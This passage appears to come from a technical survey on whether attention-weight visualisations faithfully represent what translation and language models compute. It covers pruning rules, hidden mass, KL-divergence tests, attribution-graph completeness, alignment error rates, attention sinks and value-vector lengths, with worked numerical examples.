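The full result is 2.15. A rule that keeps the two strongest lines always draws word 4. Words 1 and 3 tie for second place, so the program's method of breaking ties decides which of them is drawn. Drawing words 1 and 4 gives 3.07, while drawing words 3 and 4 gives 2.21. The hidden mass is 0.3 either way, but the first error is about fourteen times the second.

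A tool can find which hidden word is responsible for an error by using an equivalent formula from *COBS* (2026), a method for skipping parts of a long text. The formula multiplies each hidden word's weight by the difference between that word's value vector and the full context vector, adds up the results and divides by 1 − m. When the picture draws only words 1 and 4, word 2 contributes 0.1 × (−2 − 2.15) = −0.415 before the division and word 3 contributes 0.2 × (1 − 2.15) = −0.23, so word 2 causes most of the error even though it has half the weight of word 3.

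Rows are easier to compare when the length of the error is reported as a fraction of the length of the full context vector. In the example with m = 0.24, that fraction is 0.60/0.40, or 150 per cent. Each head needs a separate calculation, because an averaged row has no value vectors of its own. The fraction measures the error only in the head's output, and later layers may amplify that error or be unaffected by it.

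### Whether the picture still answers the reader's question

The amount of weight a view loses does not determine whether it is task-faithful for a reader's question. The designer can test task-faithfulness by computing the answer from the full weights and again from the drawn ones, over many sentences, and reporting how often the two answers agree. This takes little computation, but someone has to decide what readers will ask and define each question precisely.

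The easiest question to answer from a pruned view is which source word has the largest weight. Apart from ties, any rule that always keeps the largest weight in a row leads to the same answer as the full weights. Rows that a fixed threshold or the disparity filter leaves empty should count as failures.

Word order is harder to define. Suppose an output word gives 0.40 of its weight to source position 2 and 0.06 to each of positions 11 to 20, and the next output word attends only to position 5. With a threshold of 0.1, the picture shows one line to position 2 and one to position 5, so the two languages seem to share an order. But the weighted average of the positions the first word attends to is 0.40 × 2 + 0.06 × 155 = 10.1, which comes after 5 and suggests the reverse order. The picture is therefore right if word order means the order of the strongest source words, but wrong if it means the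 order of the average positions.

Dividing 1 by the sum of a row's squared weights gives a convenient measure of how diffuse the row is. A row spread evenly over n words gives n, so the result works as an effective number of words. For the sharp row of eight, applying the mass rule and rescaling lowers this number from 2.4 to 1.4. For a uniform row over 20 words, keeping the three strongest and rescaling lowers it from 20 to 3, which seriously misleads a reader who wants to know whether the model was focused.

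Coverage shows most clearly why measuring only rows isn't enough. If a source word receives 0.08 from each of ten output words, its coverage is 0.8, but a threshold of 0.1 removes all ten lines and the word looks untranslated. A source word that receives 0.30 from one output word and nothing from the rest has a coverage of only 0.30 but keeps its line, so it wrongly appears to have more coverage than the first word.

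The designer would not notice the problem from the hidden mass in each row, which might be only 0.08. Detecting it requires adding up the weights by column and reporting what share of each source word's coverage the picture leaves out. Here that share is 100 per cent. Drawing a small bar beside each source word to show its full coverage would solve the problem without restoring any lines.

### Running the model without the hidden connections

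The measures so far cover only the weights or the output of a head. To test whether the hidden connections affected the prediction, one can rerun the model with the weights of those connections set to zero. The second run should be fed the model's original output, so that both runs have the same preceding words at each step, and should remove the same connections that the picture hides. Choosing the weakest connections afresh in each layer would test the pruning rule rather than the picture, because removing weights in one layer changes the scores in the next and can change which connections are weakest.

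The experimenter also has to choose which heads to change. If the picture shows one head out of 48, masking the hidden words in that head alone leaves 47 others that can carry the same information. If the picture shows an average, masking the hidden words in every averaged head is a much stronger test. The result means little unless the experimenter reports which heads the test covered.

Comparing probabilities is more informative than checking whether the output word changed. A common measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p is the full model's probability for each possible next token and q is the probability after the pruned attention weights are hidden. It is zero if p and q are identical for every token. A value of 0.001 means that tokens drawn from the full model's predictions become, on geometric average, about 0.1 per cent less probable.

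A small enough KL divergence also guarantees that the most probable token stays the same. Mirzanejad shows that a divergence below g²/2 is sufficient, where g is the difference in probability between the full model's top two tokens. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30, the limit is 0.045. With 0.31 and 0.30, it is 0.00005, so hiding even very weak connections might change the top token when there is a near tie, like the one between "to" and "dark".

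### Keeping only the largest weights

Engineers run similar experiments to reduce the time and memory that attention needs on long texts. They let the model use only the k largest weights in each row. The recent results below come from decoder-only language models and may not hold for cross-attention in a translation model.

Benchmark scores often hardly fall when a model keeps only a small share of its attention weights. Deshmukh and colleagues kept the 2.5 per cent of tokens with the largest weights in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B except the first, and recovered almost all of the accuracy on questions that require combining facts from several documents. Xiu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention*, applied a similar limit while Qwen3-32B and a version of Llama 3 8B were generating answers. Both models matched or beat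 their full-attention scores on long-text tests, even with only a small share of the tokens.

Mirzanejad's figures are more precise than benchmark scores, which can stay the same while the model's probabilities shift. The experiment limited all heads in the last three full-attention layers of three small models to 128 or 256 of about 2,048 tokens. The table shows the mean KL divergence from the full model, with selecting the most recent tokens as a comparison.

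| Model | 128 largest weights | 256 largest weights | 128 most recent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.0011 | 0.0007 | 0.179 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0012 | 0.0006 | 0.259 |

Keeping only the 128 largest weights barely changed the probabilities, and continuations of up to 24 tokens matched the full model's in 86 of 90 cases. Keeping the same number of recent tokens instead distorted the output 60 to 220 times as much. Large weights are therefore a much better guide than recency to which tokens matter to the output, and this is modest evidence for drawing them.

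Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, ran a harsher test on nine models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They restricted every head, in every layer and at every position, to a limited set of tokens. Relatively small sets kept the prediction loss close to normal, although the size needed varied considerably between models. Random sets of the same size did much worse.

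The models also needed more tokens in longer contexts, but a smaller share of the total. Mudarisov and colleagues found this by lengthening the context from 256 to 2,048 tokens, always scoring the same last 128 tokens and allowing a 5 per cent increase in loss. In a second experiment, they surrounded the same relevant fact with up to 4,000 tokens of background text, which pushed the fact's tokens down the ranking and reduced their share of the attention. A view that keeps the ten strongest lines might therefore omit a relevant fact from a long text that it would show in a short one.

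In their main experiments, Mudarisov and colleagues left the kept weights unchanged, which shrinks the context vector. When they rescaled the weights to sum to 1, the models often needed far fewer tokens. Some of the damage in the main experiments therefore came from the shrinkage rather than from losing the hidden tokens' content. Anyone who reports this kind of test on a pruned view should state whether the weights were rescaled.

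### When the output stays the same

If the output doesn't change, the hidden connections were dispensable as a group, on that input and with that method of removal, but individual connections may still have mattered. In Mirzanejad's four-word example, hiding words 1 and 2 together moves the result only from 2.15 to 2.21, because their effects nearly cancel. Hiding word 1 alone moves it to 1.69, and hiding word 2 alone moves it to 2.61. When these results go into a simple two-way prediction, the KL divergence is 71 times as large for hiding word 1 alone as for hiding both, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model had ignored word 1.

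An unchanged output shows even less about the connections that remain in the picture. A decoder that has already written "European Economic" may well predict "Area" without using the source. The experimenter could then hide every line without changing the output, so an empty picture would pass the test. Hiding the line to "dunkel" also doesn't remove the word from the computation if the vectors of neighbouring words carry some of its meaning.

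Several different sets of connections may also be enough to preserve the output. Xiu and colleagues gave each head 2,048 tokens and varied how many of them were among its 2,048 strongest. Accuracy rose with the share of strong tokens but then levelled off, so the model didn't need the exact set that a top-k view would show. If several sets preserve the output, the fact that one of them does so doesn't show that it is the explanation.

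At least when the run rescales the weights, a changed output shows that the model used something in the hidden connections, so the view is unreliable as an account of that prediction. The test is therefore better for detecting a bad view than for confirming a good one.

### Attribution graphs with a published loss

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, gives measures of completeness for a different kind of pruned picture, the attribution graph, which traces how a language model arrived at its next token on one prompt. To build a graph, the researchers first replace the parts of the model that process each position separately with a large set of features, many of which people can interpret. The nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens and error nodes, which represent whatever the features fail to reproduce. Each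 edge shows the direct effect of one node on another.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The team therefore prunes by influence on the output:

1. For each node, take the absolute values of its incoming edges and divide them by their total, so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
2. Multiply the edges along each path to get its strength, and add up the strengths of all paths between each pair of nodes. The sum A + A² + A³ + … equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, so a program can compute it directly.
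3. Rank the nodes by their total influence on the output and keep the strongest until they account for about 80 per cent of it.
4. Rank the remaining edges in the same way and keep about 98 per cent of their influence.

This resembles the mass rule but ranks connections by their estimated effect on the output instead of their size at a single step. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep important paths while making the graphs small enough to read.

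They measure what a graph captures with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the nodes that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence that can be traced all the way from the input tokens to the output without passing through an error. When the team applies these scores to a pruned graph, the removed nodes count as errors, so pruning lowers both. For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, they report:

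| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Readers can see how much each simplification leaves out. Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, while cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12. The team also plots the replacement score against graph size. That score is stricter because a path counts only if every step survives. If 80 per cent of the influence survives at each of three steps, only 51 per cent (0.8³) survives the whole path.

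Two graphs can have similar completeness scores but quite different replacement scores, so anyone who saw only the completeness scores would think them equally good. On another prompt, a graph built with the team's preferred method had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A graph built with a simpler set of features had a completeness of 0.78 but a replacement score of 0.37.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether influence in the graph predicts effects in the model by switching off features on 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.72, which reasonably supports ranking nodes by influence. But the graphs take the attention weights from the original run as given, so they show the information that attention moved between positions without showing why the model attended to those positions.

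The published scores also don't measure how much is left out of the paper's simplified diagrams, which group features and show only the parts the team found most noteworthy. The team chose not to score these diagrams because they often omit steps that are necessary but dull.

### What a caption should state

An attention picture needs much less than an attribution graph, because hidden mass takes one subtraction per row. A caption for a pruned view should state:

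- the layers and heads, and whether the picture averages them
- the scale, including what the strongest mark stands for and whether the program rescaled the weights
- the rule for hiding connections, with its exact setting
- the hidden mass, as a median and a maximum for one sentence or as percentiles for a collection.

A caption for an invented picture of one translated sentence could read: "Lines show cross-attention in decoder layer 5 of 6, averaged over 8 heads. Line width is proportional to weight, with 5 pixels for a weight of 1 and no rescaling. Weights below 0.1 are hidden. The hidden mass has a median of 0.18 and a maximum of 0.62 (at 'spoke'); the highest in a single head is 0.91." If readers will use the picture to look for untranslated words, the caption should also give the largest coverage of any source word that has no line.

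## Comparing attention with word alignments

Most people who check an attention picture look for links between words that translate each other. They expect a line from "chat" to lead to "cat", not to a comma. In a formal version of this check, which is older than neural translation, researchers compare the picture's links with a word alignment, a list of the source words that correspond to each output word. People draw up the alignment by hand, or a program such as GIZA++ or fast-align infers it from a large collection of translated sentences.

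### Alignment error rate

Some correspondences are clear and others are debatable, so annotators can mark two kinds of link. Sure links (the set S) are unambiguous. Possible links (the set P) are acceptable but not required, and P also includes every sure link. The attention weights supply the predicted links (A), usually one per output word, to the source word with the largest weight. The alignment error rate is

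AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

where the bars count the links in a set. It is 0 if the prediction contains every sure link and nothing outside P, and 1 if none of the predicted links is even possible.

Suppose a model translates "Er hat gestern mit ihr gesprochen" as "He spoke to her yesterday":

| Output word | Sure link | Also possible | Largest attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
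| He | Er | | Er |
| spoke | gesprochen | hat | hat |
| to | mit | | mit |
| her | ihr | | ihr |
| yesterday | gestern | | gesprochen |

Three of the five predicted links are sure and four are at least possible, so the AER is 1 − (3 + 4)/(5 + 5) = 0.30. If the annotators had not accepted the auxiliary "hat" for "spoke" as a possible link, the AER would be 0.40. When annotators mark only sure links, AER is 1 minus the F1 score, as *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) points out.

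AER does not account for the size of the weights. The wrong link from "yesterday" raises AER by the same amount whether the weights on "gesprochen" and "gestern" were 0.95 and 0.01 or 0.40 and 0.38. Taking one link per output word also limits how low AER can go. If the annotators had marked both "hat" and "gesprochen" as sure, even the best five links would give an AER of 0.09.

Some output words have no counterpart in the source. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, give the example of "as a result of" in an English translation whose Chinese source has no matching words. Such words made up 4.7 to 9.2 per cent of their three test sets. They exclude these words from their AER calculation, though someone might well want to know what the model relied on to produce them.

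### Results for recurrent models

Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, measured alignment error rate (AER) on 508 hand-aligned English-German sentence pairs. The annotators had aligned existing human translations, so the team forced its models to produce those translations. A model that attended to the whole source sentence had an AER of 0.39. Two models that attended only to a window of source words had AERs of 0.34 and 0.36, close to the 0.32 of the Berkeley Aligner, a word-alignment program. An ensemble of eight models produced the team's best translations, but its AER of 0.34 was no better than that of the best single model.

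The difference between AERs of 0.39 and 0.34 may come partly from how the rows of weights were labelled. According to a footnote, Luong and colleagues assigned each row to the predicted word in the first model, but to the word just read in the other two.

Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, compared the attention of two recurrent German-to-English models with human word alignments for 508 sentence pairs. The alignment error rate was 0.60 for one model and 0.37 for the other, against 0.31 for GIZA++, and the model with the lower error rate also translated better. Within that model, however, the link between alignment and translation quality was weaker. Its attention departed from the human alignment almost twice as far for verbs as for nouns, yet it predicted verbs more accurately than nouns.

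That contrast alone doesn't prove much, because verbs might be easier to predict. Stronger evidence is that the correlation between alignment and accuracy was low among verbs and higher among nouns. Ghader and Monz conclude that translating a verb requires attention to other parts of the sentence. It is sensible for a model to attend to the subject when choosing between "speak" and "speaks", but AER counts this as a mistake if the subject gets the largest weight.

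### The displaced language pair

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared attention weights with word alignments from fast-align, using the models' own translations instead of human ones. For each output word, they checked whether the source word with the largest weight was the one fast-align had aligned with it. They also added up the weight on the source words that fast-align had aligned with each output word.

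| Direction | Largest weight matches | Weight on aligned words |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, every link appears to be off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation, since the translations were good in both directions, and they had seen an equally large divergence with other training data.

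The encoder is a likelier cause of this shift than rows labelled with the wrong words, since the other five directions presumably went through the same code. The encoder's vectors also carry information about neighbouring words, so the decoder could learn to retrieve a word from an adjacent position. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) offers some support for this explanation. Models without an encoder aligned German and English better, but they aligned Chinese and English worse, so encoder mixing can't fully explain the shift.

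A reader who knew both languages would see that the displaced links were wrong and might conclude, mistakenly, that the model was poor.

### Why Transformer attention aligns badly

Transformers translate better than recurrent models, but their attention weights often match word alignments less well. Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained three kinds of model on the same 1.9 million German-English sentence pairs. For translation into English, the attention weights had an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.385 in a convolutional model, 0.428 in a recurrent one and 0.534 in a Transformer, where they averaged the weights over the heads of the last layer. The AER of fast-align was 0.284.

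They also object that any model of this kind computes the attention weights for a step before it chooses the word, so the weights are the same whichever word it writes. When "to" and "dark" were close candidates in the Seq2Seq-Vis model, a human alignment would have linked "dark" to "dunkel" and "to" to something else, and one row of weights could not have matched both.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, examined the function of misplaced attention weight. They trained a German-to-English Transformer with six layers of four heads and tested it on 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. Averaging the heads in the best layer gave an alignment error rate (AER) of 0.477. In about 61 per cent of the errors, the output word's largest weight fell on the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop.

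The end marker's value vector had a length close to zero in every head, so attention weight on it adds very little to the context vector, and the decoder then has to rely on the tokens it has already generated. A token played this role in each of five training runs, though in one run it was the full stop instead of the end marker.

To check this interpretation, Ferrando and Costa-jussà added a little random noise to the source words' input vectors and measured how much the probability of the next output word varied. They did the same with the words already written. In the phrase "ladies and gentlemen", "gentlemen" depended heavily on the earlier output, especially "ladies", and much of its attention fell on the closing tokens. Across the test set, more than half the attention weight fell on these tokens for 49 per cent of prepositions and similar words, compared with 12 per cent of verbs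 and 7 per cent of numerals. Prepositions are often predictable from the preceding words, while numerals have to come from the source.

The full title's claim that the weights "largely explain model predictions" is too strong. The weights do seem to show when a prediction drew little on the source, but only to a reader who knows that attention then goes to the full stop or end marker. Anyone else would see a thick line to a full stop and think that the full stop mattered. The detailed match between noise and weights comes from a single sentence, and the counts by word class are only indirect support. None of this establishes that the weights on the remaining words are correct.

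Setting the weights on the closing tokens to zero lowered the alignment error rate (AER) from 0.477 to 0.393, so the remaining weights do contain some alignment information.

Relabelling the rows made a bigger difference. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà assigned each row to the word just read and chose the best layer for that labelling, the AER fell to 0.298, close to fast-align's. They still used the original labelling for their analysis, because the new one shows less about how the source influenced the output.

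### Agreement with people and agreement with the model

*Advancing Explainability in Neural Machine Translation* (Mishra, 2024) treats agreement with fast-align as a measure of explainability. The score is the average attention weight on the word pairs that fast-align links, and it tends to be higher for rows with low entropy. This is partly because a row spread evenly over 20 words gives each word a weight of only 0.05, so diffuse attention scores low whatever the model relied on.

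Li and colleagues compared AER with a measure based on the model's behaviour. For each of four explanation methods, they trained a second network to predict the translation model's choice from only the words that the method ranked highest in the source and the output so far. The measure is the second network's perplexity, and a lower value indicates that the selected words carry more information about the choice.

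AER and perplexity ranked the four methods in the same order on two of three test sets. On the third, a large Chinese-English set, gradient norms, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each word, had a worse AER than attention (0.493 against 0.421) but a better perplexity (16.5 against 27.3). Removing words one at a time and recording the change in probability came first on both measures on all three sets. Good alignment and good prediction of the model's choices therefore tend to go together, but AER can rank a method above one that predicts those choices better. Li and colleagues' perplexity measure also has a weakness, since the second network might use clues that the translation model did not use.

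In speech, Papi and colleagues compared attention with saliency maps instead of human alignments. They made the maps by hiding random parts of the audio in 20,000 trials. Besides the English recogniser with 48 heads, they tested two larger models that transcribe and translate English and Italian. Averaged over all layers and heads, the larger models' attention correlated with saliency at 0.49 to 0.63. The correlation was highest for English transcription and lowest for Italian transcription, with translation in between.

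The encoder explains part of the shortfall. When the team hid encoder vectors instead of audio, the correlations for the three models ranged from 0.52 to 0.75, and the English recogniser's correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.75. But the attention weights still differed noticeably from the measured importance of the encoder vectors, even though attention operates directly on those vectors.

Papi and colleagues take these results to mean that attention captures about 50 per cent of what matters in the input, and 52 to 75 per cent at the encoder's output. But these percentages are correlations, not shares. The share of variation that the two maps have in common is the square of the correlation, which is 24 to 40 per cent for the input and 27 to 57 per cent for the encoder's output. The phrase "half explanation" in the paper's title is therefore generous.

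A deletion test on the English recogniser supports the same conclusion. The team blanked out the audio in the order each map ranked it, and gave higher scores the faster the transcript deteriorated. Attention scored 41.2, and saliency maps reduced to the same time resolution scored 52.9. The full saliency maps scored 91.3, but they also pick out sound frequencies, which attention weights can't represent. The test may slightly favour saliency maps, because the team also made them by hiding audio.

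Speed is a good reason to keep using attention anyway. On one graphics processor, transcribing the English test set and saving the attention took about two and a half minutes, while computing the saliency maps took about 27 hours.

### Timestamps from attention

Speech recognisers also use attention to work out when each word was spoken, for subtitles or search. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (2025) notes that the raw weights can jump back and forth in time. Most methods therefore run dynamic time warping, which finds the best path through the weights that never goes backwards, and read the word boundaries off that path. The timestamps can be accurate even if a heatmap of the weights looks disorderly.

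The measured accuracy of word alignments taken from attention depends on the tolerance for boundary errors. With ten selected heads and single characters as tokens, Yeh and colleagues got an F1 score of 80.7 on TIMIT when a boundary had to be within 50 milliseconds of the true one, and 94.7 within 100. The Montreal Forced Aligner, a dedicated alignment tool, scored 91.0 and 98.0. The encoder's time resolution also matters. NVIDIA's Canary 1B has one encoder vector per 80 milliseconds of audio, while Whisper has one per 20, and Canary's best heads improved from 63.8 to 84.1 when the tolerance doubled.

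Yeh and colleagues also computed gradient norms for the encoder's vectors. With ordinary tokens and a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, these scored 63.2, about the same as averaging the upper half of Whisper's layers (64.0). A recogniser may well use sound from before or after a word to identify it. A map that showed this dependence accurately would give poor timestamps, so timing accuracy does not measure faithfulness to the computation.

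The best timestamps often require changing the weights. Whisper attaches the space before a word to the word's first token, so its attention tends not to distinguish a pause from the start of the next word. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* estimates pauses separately, from the loudness of the audio, and sharpens the attention by cubing each weight and rescaling the row. Weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This helps locate the word, but plotting the sharpened row would make the attention look far more concentrated than it was.

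*Word Level Timestamp Generation for Automatic Speech Recognition and Translation* (2025) describes a model trained to produce timestamps directly instead of deriving them from attention. It outperformed an attention-based version of Whisper of similar size at every tolerance from 240 to 480 milliseconds, though the reference timings came from an automatic aligner.

Live systems use attention for the simpler decision of whether a word is safe to show yet. *NPUsper* (2026), a version of Whisper for phones, uses the last layer's attention to check each token before displaying it. *AlignAtt4LLM* translates speech while the speaker is still talking and holds back words whose attention points to parts of the source it can't yet rely on. Those parts received 8 per cent of the attention for drafted words and 1 per cent for accepted ones. The drop shows that the filter works as designed, but not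 that the accepted translations didn't depend on those parts of the source.

### When a faithful picture should disagree

Agreement with a human alignment is good evidence that the weights can find corresponding words and that people will find the picture plausible, but it is weak evidence about what the model relied on. A head could point from "gentlemen" to the right German word even though the model wrote "gentlemen" because it had just written "ladies and". A picture with the weight on the full stop would be closer to the truth, but it would not match the human alignment.

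Wrong translations make the problem worse. Koehn and Knowles show a system that translated a German clause about police closing in on a man as "police stabbed him". If the model hardly used the rare verb "einkesselte" and guessed "stabbed" from "Polizei" and the words already written, a faithful picture would have a strong line from "stabbed" to "Polizei" and a faint one to the verb. An annotator would probably link "stabbed" to the verb it replaced, so AER would penalise the picture even though it shows how the error arose.

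Even when the model is forced to produce a correct translation, its attention weights can differ from the human alignment because they reflect the word it would have written itself. In one of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's examples, the source begins "Herr Kommissar" and the reference begins "Commissioner", but the model's own first word was "Mr". If the first row of weights favours "Herr", it disagrees with the human alignment but matches the word the model was going to write.

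The objection doesn't apply when someone wants only the alignment. Luong and colleagues used attention to find the source word behind each unknown word in the output, so that they could replace the unknown word. This raised the BLEU score of their best single model from 19.0 to 20.9, and it didn't matter whether the model had relied on the source word with the most attention. AER is a fair standard for such uses, and engineers can alter the weights to improve it. Zenkel, Wuebker and DeNero (2019), in *Adding Interpretable Attention to Neural Translation Models Improves Word Alignment*, added an extra attention layer to a Transformer and then adjusted its weights, sentence by sentence, to make a given output word more probable. The alignments were about as good as those of GIZA++. Ding and colleagues' objection doesn't apply to the adjusted weights, because they depend on the output word,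 but they are no longer the weights that the model used to translate.

Even then, the test should use the kind of translations the tool will display. Most of the AER figures above come from forcing models to reproduce correct human translations, but a translator who looks for missing lines in NMTVis needs the lines to be reliable in faulty translations, where the model may have attended quite differently. Ding and colleagues also scored their methods on the models' own output, using automatic alignments as the reference because hand-aligning it would have cost too much. For a tool meant to catch errors, a few hundred hand-aligned faulty translations would probably be worth the expense.

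## Why a weight can misstate how much a word contributes

A source word's contribution depends on more than its attention weight. The weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. The vector at a word's position also carries information from other words, so the weight shown for "cat" may partly reflect "black". On long inputs, very different sets of weights can give exactly the same output. A visualisation can therefore show every weight correctly and still mislead readers about how much each word contributed.

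### Long and short value vectors

Suppose a head gives three source words these invented weights:

| Source word | Weight | Length of value vector | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.50 |

Word A has seven times the weight of word C but contributes only about a seventh as much. A visualisation that hides weights below 0.15 shows A and B but leaves out C, even though C adds the longest vector to the sum.

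Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how much these lengths vary in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. They measured each value vector after the head's output projection, a matrix that converts the head's result into the form the rest of the layer uses. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths was on average 22 per cent of their mean, so the weight is a tolerable guide to the contribution for most pairs of words. But in the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

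Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity was almost unrelated to attention weight (0.06). A heatmap of BERT's attention weights will therefore tend to overstate the contribution of common words and understate that of rare ones.

### Attention sinks

The mismatch between weight and contribution is greatest for attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) counts a token as a sink only if it has a high weight and contributes little.

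Sinks dominate cross-attention in at least one widely used translation model. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* sums NLLB-200's cross-attention weights over all layers, heads and output steps, for 1,000 English sentences translated into each of four African languages. Special tokens, chiefly the end-of-sentence marker, received 78 to 87 per cent of the attention, while ordinary words received 9 to 17 per cent. For German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, with 200 sentences, ordinary words received 17 to 20 per cent. If twenty words share 12 per cent of the attention, their average weight is 0.006, so a line view with almost any fixed threshold would show little except lines to the end-of-sentence marker.

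The usual explanation is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add, as may happen when the next word follows from the words already written. If the head puts those weights on a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model sometimes has to put its weight on a token without content. In the proof's artificial task, the model must output the average of the preceding tokens' vectors (including the marked token's own) at one marked position, and zero everywhere else. It can't produce the zeros by shrinking the ordinary tokens' value vectors, because it needs their content at the marked position, so it has to move the weight to a token without content. Any one-layer softmax model with a small enough error must put nearly all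 its weight on the opening token at every unmarked position. In a deeper model, at least one layer must do so at some position. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the task with no weight on the opening token, because ReLU sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1.

Ran-Milo's theorem is proved only for causal self-attention. The explanation probably also applies to cross-attention, which uses the same softmax and must also contribute nothing at some steps.

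Experiments with gates support the explanation. A gate multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token, so the head can contribute almost nothing without using a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) reports that attention to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent when earlier researchers trained language models with such gates, and that the production model Qwen3-Next now uses them. Gates make heatmaps cleaner but introduce another source of error. Because they act after the weights are applied, a row can show a high weight on one word even when the gate removes most of that word's contribution.

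It is less clear why a particular token becomes the sink. The NLLB-200 study attributes its sinks to the type of token rather than its position, but the end marker always comes last, so the data can't separate the effects of type and position. Position clearly matters in the language models that *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) examines. A fixed token inserted near the start during training became the sink, but when it was inserted more than about 16 tokens in, the first token remained the sink.

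Some sinks may also contribute to the model's computation. *Attention Sinks* (2025) constructs a two-layer model in which every token after a separator attends to that separator. The separator's large value vector adds the same tag to each of these tokens, and the next layer uses the tag to select which tokens to average. Removing the separator from a visualisation of this model would hide an essential step, so it is worth checking a sink's value vector before assuming that the sink contributes nothing.

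The sinks measured in translation models do seem to contribute little. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that the sinks in their model had near-zero value vectors, and *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in M2M, a multilingual model with 418 million parameters. In BERT, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on the separator token and the length of its vector, so the two largely cancelled out.

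The NLLB-200 study recommends removing special tokens, language tags and punctuation, then rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. This is reasonable for comparing source words with one another. But in translation into Luo, where ordinary words receive 9.2 per cent of the attention, rescaling multiplies a typical weight by about 11. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.54, so a nearly inactive head appears to draw heavily on the source words. As with other pruned views, showing the total weight removed instead of rescaling would avoid this.

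### Positions that hold more than one word

Even when a value vector is long and has a large weight, most of its content may come from words other than the one that labels it. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token influenced each vector inside BERT. The token at a position typically accounted for 30.6 per cent of the influence on that position's vector after the first layer, and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth and last. At 30 per cent of positions in the last layer, some other token had more influence.

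A simple linear transformation could still identify the original token from the last layer's vector 93 per cent of the time. The vector at "cat" therefore remains recognisable as the vector for "cat", although most of the influence on it came from other tokens.

Ferrando and colleagues found less mixing in translation encoders than in BERT. A source word supplied 41 per cent of its own final vector in a six-layer German-English model and 47 per cent in the 12-layer M2M. They used a different measure, though, so the models may not actually differ in this way. By either measure, more than half of the content represented by a cross-attention line comes from words other than the source word it connects to.

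### A line from "Ivory" to "a"

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) traced a case in which the two words connected by a line gave no clue to what the line meant. The team used the tool on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model without cross-attention, so the case concerns self-attention.

One head in the middle layers attended mostly between places, people and teams. But in a text about a trip to Zambia, it gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

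To find out why, the team first tried their own sentences. From "Europe", the head attended to Zambia, the only country in the list outside Europe. From "Madrid", it attended to the footballer Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid. The head seemed to attend to whatever didn't belong. The team then tested 185 sentences that listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

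Next, the team broke down the score between "Ivory" and "a" into pairs of features, which are directions in the vectors that people can often interpret. The largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" paired with a Zambian feature at "a". If the head was linking a country to something that didn't match it, replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia should weaken the link. The weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with Zambia and to 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27.

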